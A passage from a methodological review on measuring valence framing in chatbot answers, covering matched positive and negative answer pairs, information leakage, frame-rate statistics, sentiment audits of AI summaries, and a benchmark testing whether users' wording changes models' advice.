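Tests that rely on negations therefore probably underestimate the effect of naming the bad outcome. Researchers should say which kind of wording they used and avoid mixing the two. "Will not succeed" and "will fail" may not describe the same event, because a treatment that doesn't succeed can leave a patient no worse off, while "fail" may suggest harm. The operation example avoids this problem because a patient is either alive or dead.

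### Describing every option equally fully

When an answer compares options, the writer can describe one more completely than another. For example, an answer could say that 90 of 100 patients are alive a year after the operation, but that with physiotherapy 99 are alive and one is dead. The answer then mentions the one death with physiotherapy but leaves out the ten after the operation.

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, worked out how much such mismatches matter in problems like the disease problem. Descriptions of the sure option and the gamble can each include the option's good side, its bad side or both. That gives nine combinations in the positive frame and nine in the negative. Pairing each positive-frame combination with each negative-frame one gives 81 possible framing experiments about the same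 two options.

DeKay and Dou score a description +1 if it gives only the good side, −1 if it gives only the bad side and 0 if it gives both. They predict that more people will choose the gamble as its score rises relative to the sure option's. In the standard disease problem, the gamble's description gives both sides and scores 0, while the sure option's scores +1 in the positive frame and −1 in the negative. The gamble's score minus the sure option's is therefore −1 in the positive frame and +1 in the negative, which predicts the usual framing effect.

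DeKay's later experiment used the same 18 combinations, and the results show how far a researcher could push the effect in either direction:

| Frame | Sure option described by | Gamble described by | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | its good side only | its bad side only | 11% |
| Negative | its bad side only | its good side only | 82% |
| Positive | its bad side only | its good side only | 62% |
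| Negative | its good side only | its bad side only | 21% |

The framing effect is 71 percentage points between the top two rows and 41 points in the opposite direction between the bottom two, although every description was true of the same options. Seven of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant effect even when both frames described the same sides of each option.

When two answers compare options, each answer should give the same kind of figure for every option. If the positive version gives only the number of survivors for the operation, it should do the same for physiotherapy, and the negative version should give only the number of deaths for both.

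### How readers understand the numbers

A number in a sentence can mean "at least" that number. Someone who says "I have 20 dollars" in a shop may have 25. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the two frames of the disease problem are not equivalent, because the first describes a better result.

*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment from 2014 in which participants chose between two plans for 600 people in a war zone and then said how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of the participants, 64% read it as "at least" that number, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Only those who read it as "at least" showed a framing effect. When the text gave both parts of the outcome, such as 200 people saved and 400 not saved, the share answering "at least" fell to 24%, the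 share answering "exactly" rose to 59%, and the framing effect disappeared.

Mandel argues that many choices that look inconsistent are sensible given how people read the numbers. But participants reported their reading after choosing, so the choice may have influenced the report. A better test is to add the word "exactly" to the numbers, which should remove the effect if it comes from people reading them loosely. When Mandel tried this in another experiment, the gap between the frames fell from 32 points to 16. With about 38 people in each group, a fall of that size could be due to chance.

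In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect with the word "exactly" added. They also report results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses a version with "exactly" in his classes. Across 250 participants over two years, 63% chose the sure option in the positive frame and 25% in the negative. "At least" readings are clearly common, but they seem to cause little, if any, of the framing effect in the disease problem.

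A pair of answers could still be distorted if readers take each number as a minimum. A patient who takes "90 are alive" to mean at least 90 expects a better result than one who takes "10 are dead" to mean at least 10. Giving both figures would make the meaning clearer, but it would turn each text into a both-frames answer, which states the favourable and unfavourable figures together, and leave hardly any difference in framing to test.

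A more practical solution is to say in the same sentence where the number comes from. Context strongly affects how people read a number. When Mandel's participants learned that only 200 doses of a vaccine were available, 71% read "200" in the positive frame as "at most 200". A count of past patients is probably less ambiguous than a forecast, so the answers should say "of every 100 patients who had this operation, 90 were alive one year later" instead of "90 will be alive".

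### Removing verdicts and hedges

The negative version still contains the verdict "sadly", and its "around" and "may" make its figure sound less certain than the positive version's. The positive version still recommends the operation. Zhang and colleagues had a useful rule for this when they rewrote some of their prompts in a conversational style. Each rewrite had to keep every number and could not add any emotion, recommendation, evaluation or reason.

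An answer without any advice would be unusual for a chatbot, so it is better to give both versions the same advice than to remove it. The finished pair is:

- Positive: "Of every 100 patients who had this operation, 90 were alive one year later. Most patients could walk without pain afterwards, and most patients missed four months of work. Whether it is right for you depends on how much the pain limits your life."
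- Negative: "Of every 100 patients who had this operation, 10 were dead one year later. Most patients could walk without pain afterwards, and most patients missed four months of work. Whether it is right for you depends on how much the pain limits your life."

The answers are the same length and differ only in "90 were alive" and "10 were dead". The repetition of "most patients" is clumsy but deliberate. If the second sentence began "Most could walk", "most" would seem to refer to the ten who died in the negative version.

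### Information leakage

Even this pair may convey different information to readers. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two sentences are logically equivalent if each implies the other, as these do. They are information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing else that matters to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. If the listener can learn something relevant from that choice, the frame leaks information.

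*Framing effects and rationality*, a later chapter by Sher and McKenzie, explains how a listener can learn more from one sentence than from another that means the same. A patient who is told that 90 patients were alive also learns that the doctor chose to say so, and "the doctor said that 90 were alive" does not imply "the doctor said that 10 were dead". If doctors tend to use the two sentences in different circumstances, the choice is evidence about the circumstances.

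The argument is a simple application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let C be a background fact, such as that the treatment works better than the usual one. If speakers are more likely to use the positive frame when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | positive frame) > P(C | negative frame).

Suppose that 50 of 100 treatments are better than the usual one, and that doctors use the positive frame for 80% of those but only 60% of the others. Then 40 of the 70 treatments they describe positively are better than the usual one, compared with 10 of the 30 they describe negatively. A patient who hears the positive frame should therefore put the chance that the treatment is better at 57%, and a patient who hears the negative frame should put it at 33%. It is reasonable for the first patient to be keener on the treatment.

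*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experimental evidence that speakers do choose frames in this way. McKenzie and Nelson (2003) studied how people describe a four-ounce cup with water up to the two-ounce line. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. They tended to name whatever had increased relative to their reference point, the state they were comparing it with. By the same logic, a doctor who mentions survival suggests that more patients survive than with the standard treatment.

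The choice of wording can also reveal the speaker's attitude. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues (1989), people playing the role of research managers gave a team more money when its record was described as 30 successful projects out of 50 than when it was described as 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie told people that a team was either very impressive or very unimpressive and asked them to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to report the number of successes when the team was impressive. Managers who react to the wording are therefore using a clue that tends to accompany better teams.

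Listeners seem to notice such clues. McKenzie and colleagues asked people how lean some minced beef was compared with other beef on the market. People rated it leaner when it was labelled "85% lean" than when it was labelled "15% fat". Although each person saw both labels, 45% gave them different ratings. In another experiment, a doctor could tell a patient either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of participants thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of words influence her, although participants had seen a pie chart showing both groups.

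Word order can also convey information. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 Americans a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and others read the reverse. Participants then had to say which group was naturally better. Among the 29% who did not cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. Among the rest, the shares were 51% and 29%. If one version of an answer says surgery is "as safe as radiation", the other version should therefore say the same, because "radiation is as safe as surgery" could suggest that surgery is the standard.

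Leakage may not explain all framing effects. The beef ratings also fit the simpler explanation that "lean" has pleasant associations. McKenzie and colleagues say that the evidence does not yet support a leakage explanation for risky choice. In the disease problem, both options have the same frame, so it's unclear why a speaker who says "saved" would be recommending one over the other.

### Whether a chatbot's choice of frame tells readers anything

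A language model may have learned from human writing to describe better treatments in positive terms, but its choice of frame could also have other causes. Chatbot A from the first section counts survivors for every treatment, so readers can't infer from its wording how one treatment compares with others. Chatbot B repeats the user's wording, so its frame depends only on what the user wrote. A chatbot that copies a figure from a medical article might pass on the author's attitude.

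Researchers can test whether a model's choice of frame carries information by adapting Sher and McKenzie's experiment. They could tell a model that 90 of 100 patients are alive a year after an operation, and that the usual figure for such operations is either 80 or 97. They would then ask the model many times to describe the result to a patient without mentioning the usual figure. If the model uses the positive frame more often when the usual figure is 80, its wording carries information about how the operation compares with similar ones, whereas equal rates would mean it carries none.

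Readers may draw the inference either way, because they are used to human speakers. Holmes and colleagues tested people's sensitivity to such clues with two kinds of question, both about a journalist with a known or unknown bias. One kind gave the journalist's belief and asked which of two sentences the journalist would write. The other gave the sentence and asked what the journalist seemed to believe. Both would work with a chatbot in place of the journalist:

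- "A chatbot has information that this operation is safer than most. Is it more likely to write that 90 of 100 patients were alive or that 10 were dead?"
- "A chatbot wrote that 10 of 100 patients were dead after one year. Does it seem to rate this operation as safer or less safe than most?"

Asking other participants the same questions about a doctor would show whether people treat the two speakers differently. Another test is to tell some readers that a computer picked the sentence at random from two with the same meaning, so they have no reason to infer anything from the frame. If the framing effect shrinks in this group, inference probably caused part of it. If it stays the same, associations or some other process are more likely causes.

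In an experiment on users, a researcher normally assigns the frames at random, so the wording contains no clue to the quality of the treatment. But the participants don't know this, and any inference they draw from the wording becomes part of the measured effect. The pair is still usable because users of a real chatbot may draw the same inference, but this affects what we should conclude about neutral wording. Researchers can reduce leakage by adding the same comparison to both answers, such as "This is a typical result for operations of this kind", so that readers have less to guess.

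### Checking a pair

Software can do the simplest checks, such as confirming that the two figures add up to the denominator, that both answers give the same time span, and that the text outside the reworded phrase is identical. It can also search for words such as "only", "sadly" and "fortunately". Zhang and colleagues used a program to confirm that the probabilities in each pair were exact complements. But such a program would accept "90 do well" and "10 die", because the numbers add up to 100 even though the outcomes are not complementary. A language model's approval is not enough either, as the rewrites by Hwang and colleagues show.

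People therefore need to read the pairs as well. Two reviewers can compare each pair with the list of facts and check whether every person in the statistic fits exactly one of the two descriptions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two reviewers read all 240 situations, looking for factual errors and for wording that was uneven in severity or evaluation. The researchers revised any situation that failed and repeated the automatic and human checks.

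A blind review is useful when the two answers come from a model and differ in more than one phrase. The researcher hides the survival figures and asks reviewers to guess which answer is positive. If they do better than chance, the rest of the text contains clues. Reviewers can also rate each answer separately without knowing its frame. Zhang and colleagues had three people rate models' answers from 1 to 5 for how risky they made an action seem, how directly they guided the user and how certain they sounded. Agreement between the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 for risk, 0.48 for directness and 0.42 for certainty. Because agreement was modest, such a check needs more raters, or scales that describe what each score means.

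The next check needs ordinary readers, each of whom sees one version. With the text out of sight, they answer the same questions:

- Of every 100 patients who had the operation, how many were alive one year later?
- How many were dead?
- Did the answer mean exactly that number, at least that number or at most that number?

Readers of both versions should give the same figures about equally often. If readers of the negative version often get the number of survivors wrong, any difference in decisions between the two groups may come from trouble with subtraction. The third question shows whether readers of one version are more likely to take a number to mean "at least" that many.

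The same readers can then rate, from "definitely not" to "definitely", whether the writer thinks the patient should have the operation. They can also say whether it seems safer or less safe than similar operations. A difference between the versions could come from a leftover verdict or from leakage. In the finished pair above, it can only come from the frame, because nothing else differs. For longer answers, the researcher can make the text around the figures identical again and repeat the questions. If the difference disappears, something in the surrounding text caused it.

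It also helps to write a control pair that differs in wording but not in frame, such as "90 were alive one year later" and "90 were living one year later". This shows how much rewording alone changes decisions. Hwang and colleagues made this comparison with three small language models as the decision-makers. Rewrites that emphasised different values changed 36% to 47% of the models' decisions, but plain paraphrases changed 18% to 22%. Without the paraphrases, a reader could have attributed all the changes to the emphasis on values.

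## Recording which frame a model uses

In an equivalent-fact pair, the researcher decides which frame each text uses. When a user asks a chatbot for advice, the wording comes from the model. To find out what users read, researchers therefore have to collect ordinary answers and record how each one frames the facts. The main result is the frame rate, the share of answers in the positive frame.

### Collecting and marking the answers

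The questions should resemble what users ask, and their facts must be fixed. Otherwise, one answer might give 90% survival and another 85%. The facts can go in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 propose 288 situations in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, then refined 60 in each area. The facts can also come from a source text. Yun and colleagues took treatments and conditions from published reviews of medical evidence, inserted them into question templates, and gave the models abstracts of the relevant trials.

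A source text is more realistic, but it has its own frame, and an abstract that reports mortality may lead to an answer about deaths. To see which frame a model uses when the prompt favors neither, researchers can give both figures ("90 were alive and 10 were dead") and reverse their order in half the runs. The model should answer many times in its usual style. Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a form with a recommendation, some scores and a short explanation, which makes advice easy to compare but may change how a model words its facts.

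Before reading any answers, the researcher decides which outcome counts as favourable. Each statement about that outcome then gets a mark:

| Statement | Frame | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| "90 of 100 patients are alive at one year." | Positive | Neutral |
| "One-year mortality is 10%." | Negative | Neutral |
| "Only 10 of 100 patients die, which is reassuringly low." | Negative | Favourable |
| "Sadly, just 90 of 100 patients are alive at one year." | Positive | Unfavourable |
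| "10 of 100 patients are not alive at one year." | Negative, by negation | Neutral |
| "At one year, 90 of 100 patients are alive and 10 are dead." | Both | Neutral |
| "The operation is usually safe." | No figure | Favourable |

Negations need their own mark because they seem to affect readers less than a named bad outcome does.

An answer can contain several such statements, so the researcher next sorts whole answers by the frames they use. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers use only the positive frame, 15 use only the negative frame, 20 use both and 5 give no figure. The frame rate is 60%, but the researcher should report all four numbers because chatbots that word their answers differently can have the same frame rate. Chatbot C from the first section, which always states both figures, has a frame rate of zero, and so does a chatbot that mentions only deaths.

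### How precise the frame rate is

For a single question, the usual margin of error formula for a percentage works. If 80% of 50 answers use the positive frame, the 95% margin is about 11 percentage points either way.

Averaging over many questions is harder, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. With q questions and m answers to each, the standard error of an average frame rate p is roughly

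√[ p(1 − p)/(qm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ],

where ρ is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if the model always uses the same frame for a given question. With 100 questions, 20 answers to each and a frame rate of 50%, the margin of error is 2 points when ρ is 0, 7 points when it is 0.5 and 10 points when it is 1. In the last case, the 2,000 answers contain no more information than 100 would.

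Values of ρ near 1 are realistic. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe probabilities in words and repeated each request ten times. GPT-5.4 chose the same words every time. Adding questions is therefore usually better than collecting more answers to the same ones.

Researchers can also get the margin of error without estimating ρ, by resampling whole questions. Zhang and colleagues did this for their measure of changed advice. They drew 240 situations at random from their set of 240, allowing repeats, kept all the answers for each one, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 5,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The same procedure works for a frame rate.

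### Frame rates by recommendation and by the user's wording

An average frame rate can hide two patterns that matter more to users. A model might report survivors when it recommends an operation and deaths when it advises against one, so the wording reinforces the advice. It might also repeat whichever frame the user wrote. Splitting the frame rate by the model's recommendation and by the user's wording can reveal both patterns.

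The numbers in this table are invented. A model answers the operation question 400 times, and each answer uses exactly one frame. Half of the prompts give the outcome as 90 of 100 patients alive at one year, and the other half give it as 10 of 100 dead.

| The user wrote about | The model recommended the operation | The model advised against it | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 135 of 150 positive (90%) | 30 of 50 positive (60%) | 165 of 200 positive (82.5%) |
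| Deaths | 45 of 90 positive (50%) | 22 of 110 positive (20%) | 67 of 200 positive (33.5%) |
| Either | 180 of 240 positive (75%) | 52 of 160 positive (32.5%) | 232 of 400 positive (58%) |

The rate of answers about survivors is 42.5 points higher when the model recommends the operation than when it advises against it, a difference that the fairly balanced overall rate of 58% does not show. Part of this gap arises because users who wrote about survivors got both more recommendations and more answers about survivors. Among users who wrote the same thing, the gap is 30 points, which better measures how closely the frame is tied to the advice.

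The user's wording makes a difference of 49 points overall. This is the gap to report for copying, since the researcher controls what the user writes. A gap of 100 points would mean the model always repeats the user's frame, as chatbot B does, and a negative gap would mean it tends to use the opposite frame.

When an answer compares options, the researcher can mark the statements about each option separately. For example, an answer that recommends surgery might say that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery but that 15 of 100 die after radiation. The researcher then compares the frame rate, here the share of positive statements, for the recommended option with the rate for the rejected one.

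None of this proves that the recommendation causes the choice of frame, because something else in the situation could affect both. A better test is to change a fact that should affect the advice but is unrelated to survival. In the operation example, half of the prompts could describe a patient in severe pain and half a patient in mild pain, with the same survival figures. If answers about the patient in severe pain more often give the number of survivors instead of deaths, the model uses the positive frame more often when the case for operating is stronger.

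### Evidence that models copy the user's wording

Existing studies come close to measuring this kind of copying, but they don't count frames. Zhang and colleagues had three raters score 140 pairs of answers. Each pair answered the same question, asked once with a positive probability and once with a negative one, and the raters didn't know which was which. The answers to the negative wording made the action seem slightly riskier, with an average rating of 3.51 out of 5 compared with 3.24 for the positive wording. This difference could arise because the answers repeated the user's figure or because they gave more cautious advice after negative wording.

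Yun and colleagues checked whether positive and negative questions led to answers with different numbers. They scored each pair of answers from 0 to 1 by dividing the count of numbers that appeared in both answers by the count that appeared in either. Answers to a positive and a negative question scored only 0.01 to 0.08 lower, depending on the model, than two answers to the same positive question. Replacing "90 alive" with "10 dead" would have lowered the score, so the negative questions probably didn't cause many such switches. But those questions, such as "How ineffective is X for Y?", contained no figure for the model to copy.

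The evidence that models copy words in general is more direct. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models continue conversations from films, radio interviews and language-learning dialogues, and compared the results with what the original speaker had said. In 79% of comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the other person's words than the original speaker did. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, generally copied less. These results make it plausible that models also copy frames, but they don't show how often this happens in advice.

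Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, made a table much like the invented one above. He put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative wording, and had the model classify its own answers. Half of the answers to positive wording were positive, compared with 35% for negative wording and 15% for neutral. But "positive" meant that the answer agreed with the claim in the question, such as that coffee improves concentration. The wordings also added certainty ("it's obvious") or doubt ("it's dubious"), so they changed more than the frame. The paper's text and table give different counts of negative answers. The table is therefore useful as a layout but not as evidence about valence framing.

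### Audits that compare the sentiment of a summary with its source

Most published audits examine summaries instead of advice. The best known is the one by Alessa and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini did the labelling. Their score is

φ = (1/n) Σ I(source label ≠ summary label),

where n is the number of summaries and I is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

The first version of the audit covered four models and gave the average of about 22% mentioned earlier. The final version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), puts the average at 26.42% and adds an experiment on purchases. The increase comes entirely from two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, whose results Alessa and colleagues gave in replies to peer reviewers. Each model summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics.

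| Model | Label changed, news interviews | Label changed, product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| Average | 30.5% | 22.4% |

Few summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse. Among the first four models, such reversals made up less than 1% of news summaries and at most 4% of review summaries. Nearly all the changes were to or from "neutral". The most common change was from positive to neutral for reviews and from negative to neutral for news.

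Some of these changes may be errors by the labelling model. Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini by having it guess the star ratings of 500 reviews. After they grouped the ratings into positive, neutral and negative, 92% of its guesses were right. If it mislabelled 8% of all texts at random, about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed (1 − 0.92² = 0.154). The true share is probably lower, because a model that mislabels a review is likely to mislabel its summary in the same way. Even so, three of the six models scored between 14.5% and 16% on reviews, so labelling errors could account for much of their scores.

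A peer reviewer raised a separate concern that many texts mix good and bad points but get only one label. Alessa and colleagues replied that they were looking for broad shifts in sentiment. In one of their examples, a customer likes a tablet's apps, speed and appearance, dislikes its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The summary mentions the apps, storage, battery and return, but leaves out the speed and appearance. The label changed from neutral for the original text to negative for the summary. Omitting some of the praise changed the emphasis but did not turn any fact into its complement.

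Sentiment labels can also miss a change of frame. A summary that turns "90 of 100 patients are alive" into "only 10 of 100 patients die, which is reassuringly low" has switched frames, but its sentiment label may well stay the same or become more positive. The true rate at which models switch between equivalent descriptions could therefore be higher or lower than 26.42%.

### Hotel summaries on Tripadvisor

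In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) collected the AI summaries that Tripadvisor shows customers for 905 hotels in 21 American cities, along with 96,630 customer reviews. They scored both with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

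Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries soften criticism, but even fair summaries could score higher than the average review. VADER combines scores for individual words, and a text with many favourable words quickly gets close to 1. Suppose 86 of a hotel's 100 reviews score 0.95 and 14 score −0.8, for an average of about 0.71. A fair summary that describes what most guests liked and then mentions the complaints could still score 0.94, because most of its words are favourable. This gap would also tend to be larger for hotels with more bad reviews.

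In *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, a response given at the same conference, Holtz (2026) asked whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment. He also thought it was too early to generalise from one website and one summarising system. The audit of Amazon reviews supports his caution, since the most common change there was towards neutral, not positive.

Counting opinions would avoid the problem with averages. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), human annotators saw a list of the positive and negative opinions in a set of reviews and checked which ones each summary left out. To detect valence framing as well, annotators would need to check the wording of each fact the summary kept, for example whether it reports the 14% of guests who complained about noise or the 86% who did not.

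### Frame In, Frame Out

Unlike these audits, *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares models with human summarisers. It covers 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC News articles, written by 27 systems. Three models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation. In one example, the human summary reports which kinds of meat a study found in South African burgers and sausages, while the system's summary describes a growing scandal.

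Pastorino and Moosavi also corrected for errors by the three models, a step that a frame-rate study could borrow. A linguist labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert when unsure. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" labels, and they judged 16.3% of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed" to be framed after all. If the models label a share j of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is

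0.778j + 0.163(1 − j).

A system with half its summaries labelled as framed therefore has a corrected rate of 47%. The correction assumes that the three models make the same kinds of error for every system. If they are more likely to mislabel fluent prose as framed, the corrected rate will still be too high for the systems that write most fluently.

Human summaries had a corrected rate of 31% for health and science and about 53% for politics. Large models such as GPT-4 often exceeded the human rate, especially in politics, while smaller and older models often fell below it. Pastorino and Moosavi suggest that the weaker models' summaries may have been too poor to convey an interpretation. Models with extra training on these BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 points lower than the same models without it.

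These rates are a poor measure of valence framing. The definition of "framed" includes selective emphasis and omission, and a one-sentence summary has to omit nearly everything in the article. A model could also report the number of survivors in every story about an accident without any of its summaries counting as framed.

### Probabilities in words

A model can also describe a risk without giving a number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models a set of estimated probabilities for an event, such as a catastrophic flood, and asked them to choose one of seven expressions from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices were close to what experts mean by these expressions, with an average error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for seven other models. All nine models tended to make events sound more likely than they were, though GPT-5.4's tendency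 was negligible.

Making a flood sound more likely than it is changes the content, so it isn't valence framing. The prompt also named the event, so a model could describe the chance of a flood but not the chance of staying dry. To test framing, a researcher could let the model write its own sentence, then record which outcome the sentence names and, separately, whether its wording fits the probability.

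### Whether people and models can mark frames reliably

Researchers usually report agreement between markers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The formula is κ = (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of statements on which two markers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two markers each mark 80% of statements as positive and 20% as negative, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is 0.84.

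*Frame In, Frame Out* reports a kappa of 0.62 between the three models' votes and the expert labels, which does not show how often two experts working separately would agree. Zhang and colleagues' raters reached about the same level of agreement on risk. People should agree more often about whether a sentence counts the living or the dead, because this takes much less interpretation. A frame-rate study can check this by having two people independently label a few hundred statements.

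Marking thousands of answers will probably require a model, and models are sensitive to how the marking question is worded. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 models as judges of truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and attempts to get forbidden help from a chatbot. They asked about each item in two opposite ways, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?", and counted how often the two answers contradicted each other. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.8% of items, GPT-4o on 7.6%, and the smallest Llama model on 66%. Llama models tended to say yes to either question, while OpenAI's models tended to say no.

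An error of this kind could be as large as the difference in frame rates that the researcher wants to detect. If the researcher asks a judge that tends to say no, "Does this sentence use the positive frame?", the measured frame rate will be too low. It is safer to ask which outcome the sentence names and offer "alive", "dead", "both" and "neither" in random order. The researcher can also ask the question in two opposite ways and have a person resolve any contradictions. For simple facts, a search for words such as "alive", "survive", "die" and "mortality" will settle most cases without a judge.

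### Which measures cover 2026 models

None of these audits measured a frame rate for equivalent facts on any model. Two large studies use the word "framing" to mean other things. *Not What, But How* (2026) assigned about 16 million labels to 1.1 million answers, covering matters such as cultural perspective and how human the model sounds. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses "framing" to mean accepting a user's description of a situation without challenging it.

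| Measure | Newest models tested | Run on 2026 models? |
|---|---|---|
| Frame rate for equivalent facts | None | No |
| Frame rate by the model's recommendation | None | No |
| Frame rate by the user's wording | None, but Zhang and colleagues' risk ratings include answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Only indirectly |
| Sentiment change in summaries, Alessa and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, from 2025 | No |
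| "Framed" news summaries, Pastorino and Moosavi | GPT-4 and other models of its time | No |
| Sentiment of hotel summaries, Quan and Shen | Tripadvisor's summaries as of November 2025, model not named | No |
| Probabilities in words, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| Contradictions by model judges, *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* | GPT-5, from 2025 | No |

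## Testing whether the user's wording changes the model's advice

Users can also frame their questions positively or negatively. To measure question-framing sensitivity, a researcher asks the model the same question in both frames, in separate conversations, and checks whether the advice changes. This test needs no human participants, so it is easy to run on thousands of questions.

### FrameBench-HPS

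FrameBench-HPS, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the most thorough test of this kind. It has 240 situations, each written with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome. Each chance is given in a positive wording, a negative wording and one meant to be neutral, which makes 2,880 prompts. In one situation, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The positive version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the negative version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Every prompt ends with "What should I do?"

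Seven models answered each prompt in a new conversation. Besides recommending "yes", "no" or "uncertain", they gave scores from 1 to 5 for risk, actionability and their own confidence. Zhang and colleagues then compared the recommendations y⁺ (after the positive wording) and y⁻ (after the negative wording) for every combination of situation, probability and model:

category change rate = (1/n) Σ I(y⁺ ≠ y⁻)

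direct reversal rate = (1/n) Σ I(one of y⁺ and y⁻ is "yes" and the other is "no")

Here n is the number of combinations, and I is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The rates in the first section come from 6,644 combinations with valid answers to all three wordings. Of these, 2,153 (32.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30.5% to 34.4%) changed category, but only 42 (0.63%) reversed directly. The other 2,111 changes, or 98%, were into or out of "uncertain".

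When the advice changed, it was usually less favourable after the negative wording than after the positive wording. It went from uncertain to no in 1,301 cases and from yes to uncertain in 681, which together make up 92% of all changes. Random variation would have made the advice more favourable about as often as less favourable, so the negative wording does make models more cautious. It also makes them more definite. The models rated their own confidence 0.35 points higher after the negative wording, and three human raters found those answers more directive (3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.23).

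The difference between "uncertain" and "no" could matter a lot to someone considering an operation, because they have reason to ask a surgeon more questions if the answer is "uncertain" and to stop asking if it is "no".

| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Rise in the model's risk score after negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
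| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, one of the oldest and smallest of the seven, raises the average considerably. The other six average about 27%.

Zhang and colleagues report the scores at each probability, but not the changes in advice. The negative wording raised the risk score by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. One possible reason is that the negative wording contains a large number when success is unlikely ("an 80% chance that it will not") and a small one when success is likely. Another is that a 20% chance of success is already a good reason for the model to refuse. The test can't separate these explanations, because the chances of success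 and failure always add up to 100%. The operation example, with 90% survival, is just outside the tested range, but the trend suggests that the wording would have a small effect on its risk score.

### Subtracting the noise floor

A model can also change its answer when nothing in the prompt has changed. The noise floor is how often this happens, and any comparison of two wordings includes it. A model that gave random advice would have a high rate of category change without being sensitive to framing at all. The quantity to report is therefore

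excess disagreement = cross-frame disagreement − same-prompt disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues measured both rates for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They rewrote 32 of the situations in a conversational style and ran every prompt three times with temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. Two runs of the same prompt still disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons. Runs with positive wording disagreed with runs with negative wording in 34.3%. The difference is 27.2 percentage points, so the wording accounts for about four-fifths of the disagreement between positive and negative runs.

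The effect also doesn't depend on the stiff style of the original templates. On the same 32 situations, the category changed in 36.8% of pairs with those templates and in 34.2% with the conversational versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures are averages over three models that differed widely. With the conversational prompts, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%. In the full benchmark, Gemini had changed more often than Claude, so the ranking of models can depend on the situations and the style of the prompts. The noise floor also has to be measured separately for each model. If Gemini's were 12%, for example, little of its 14.1% would be due to framing.

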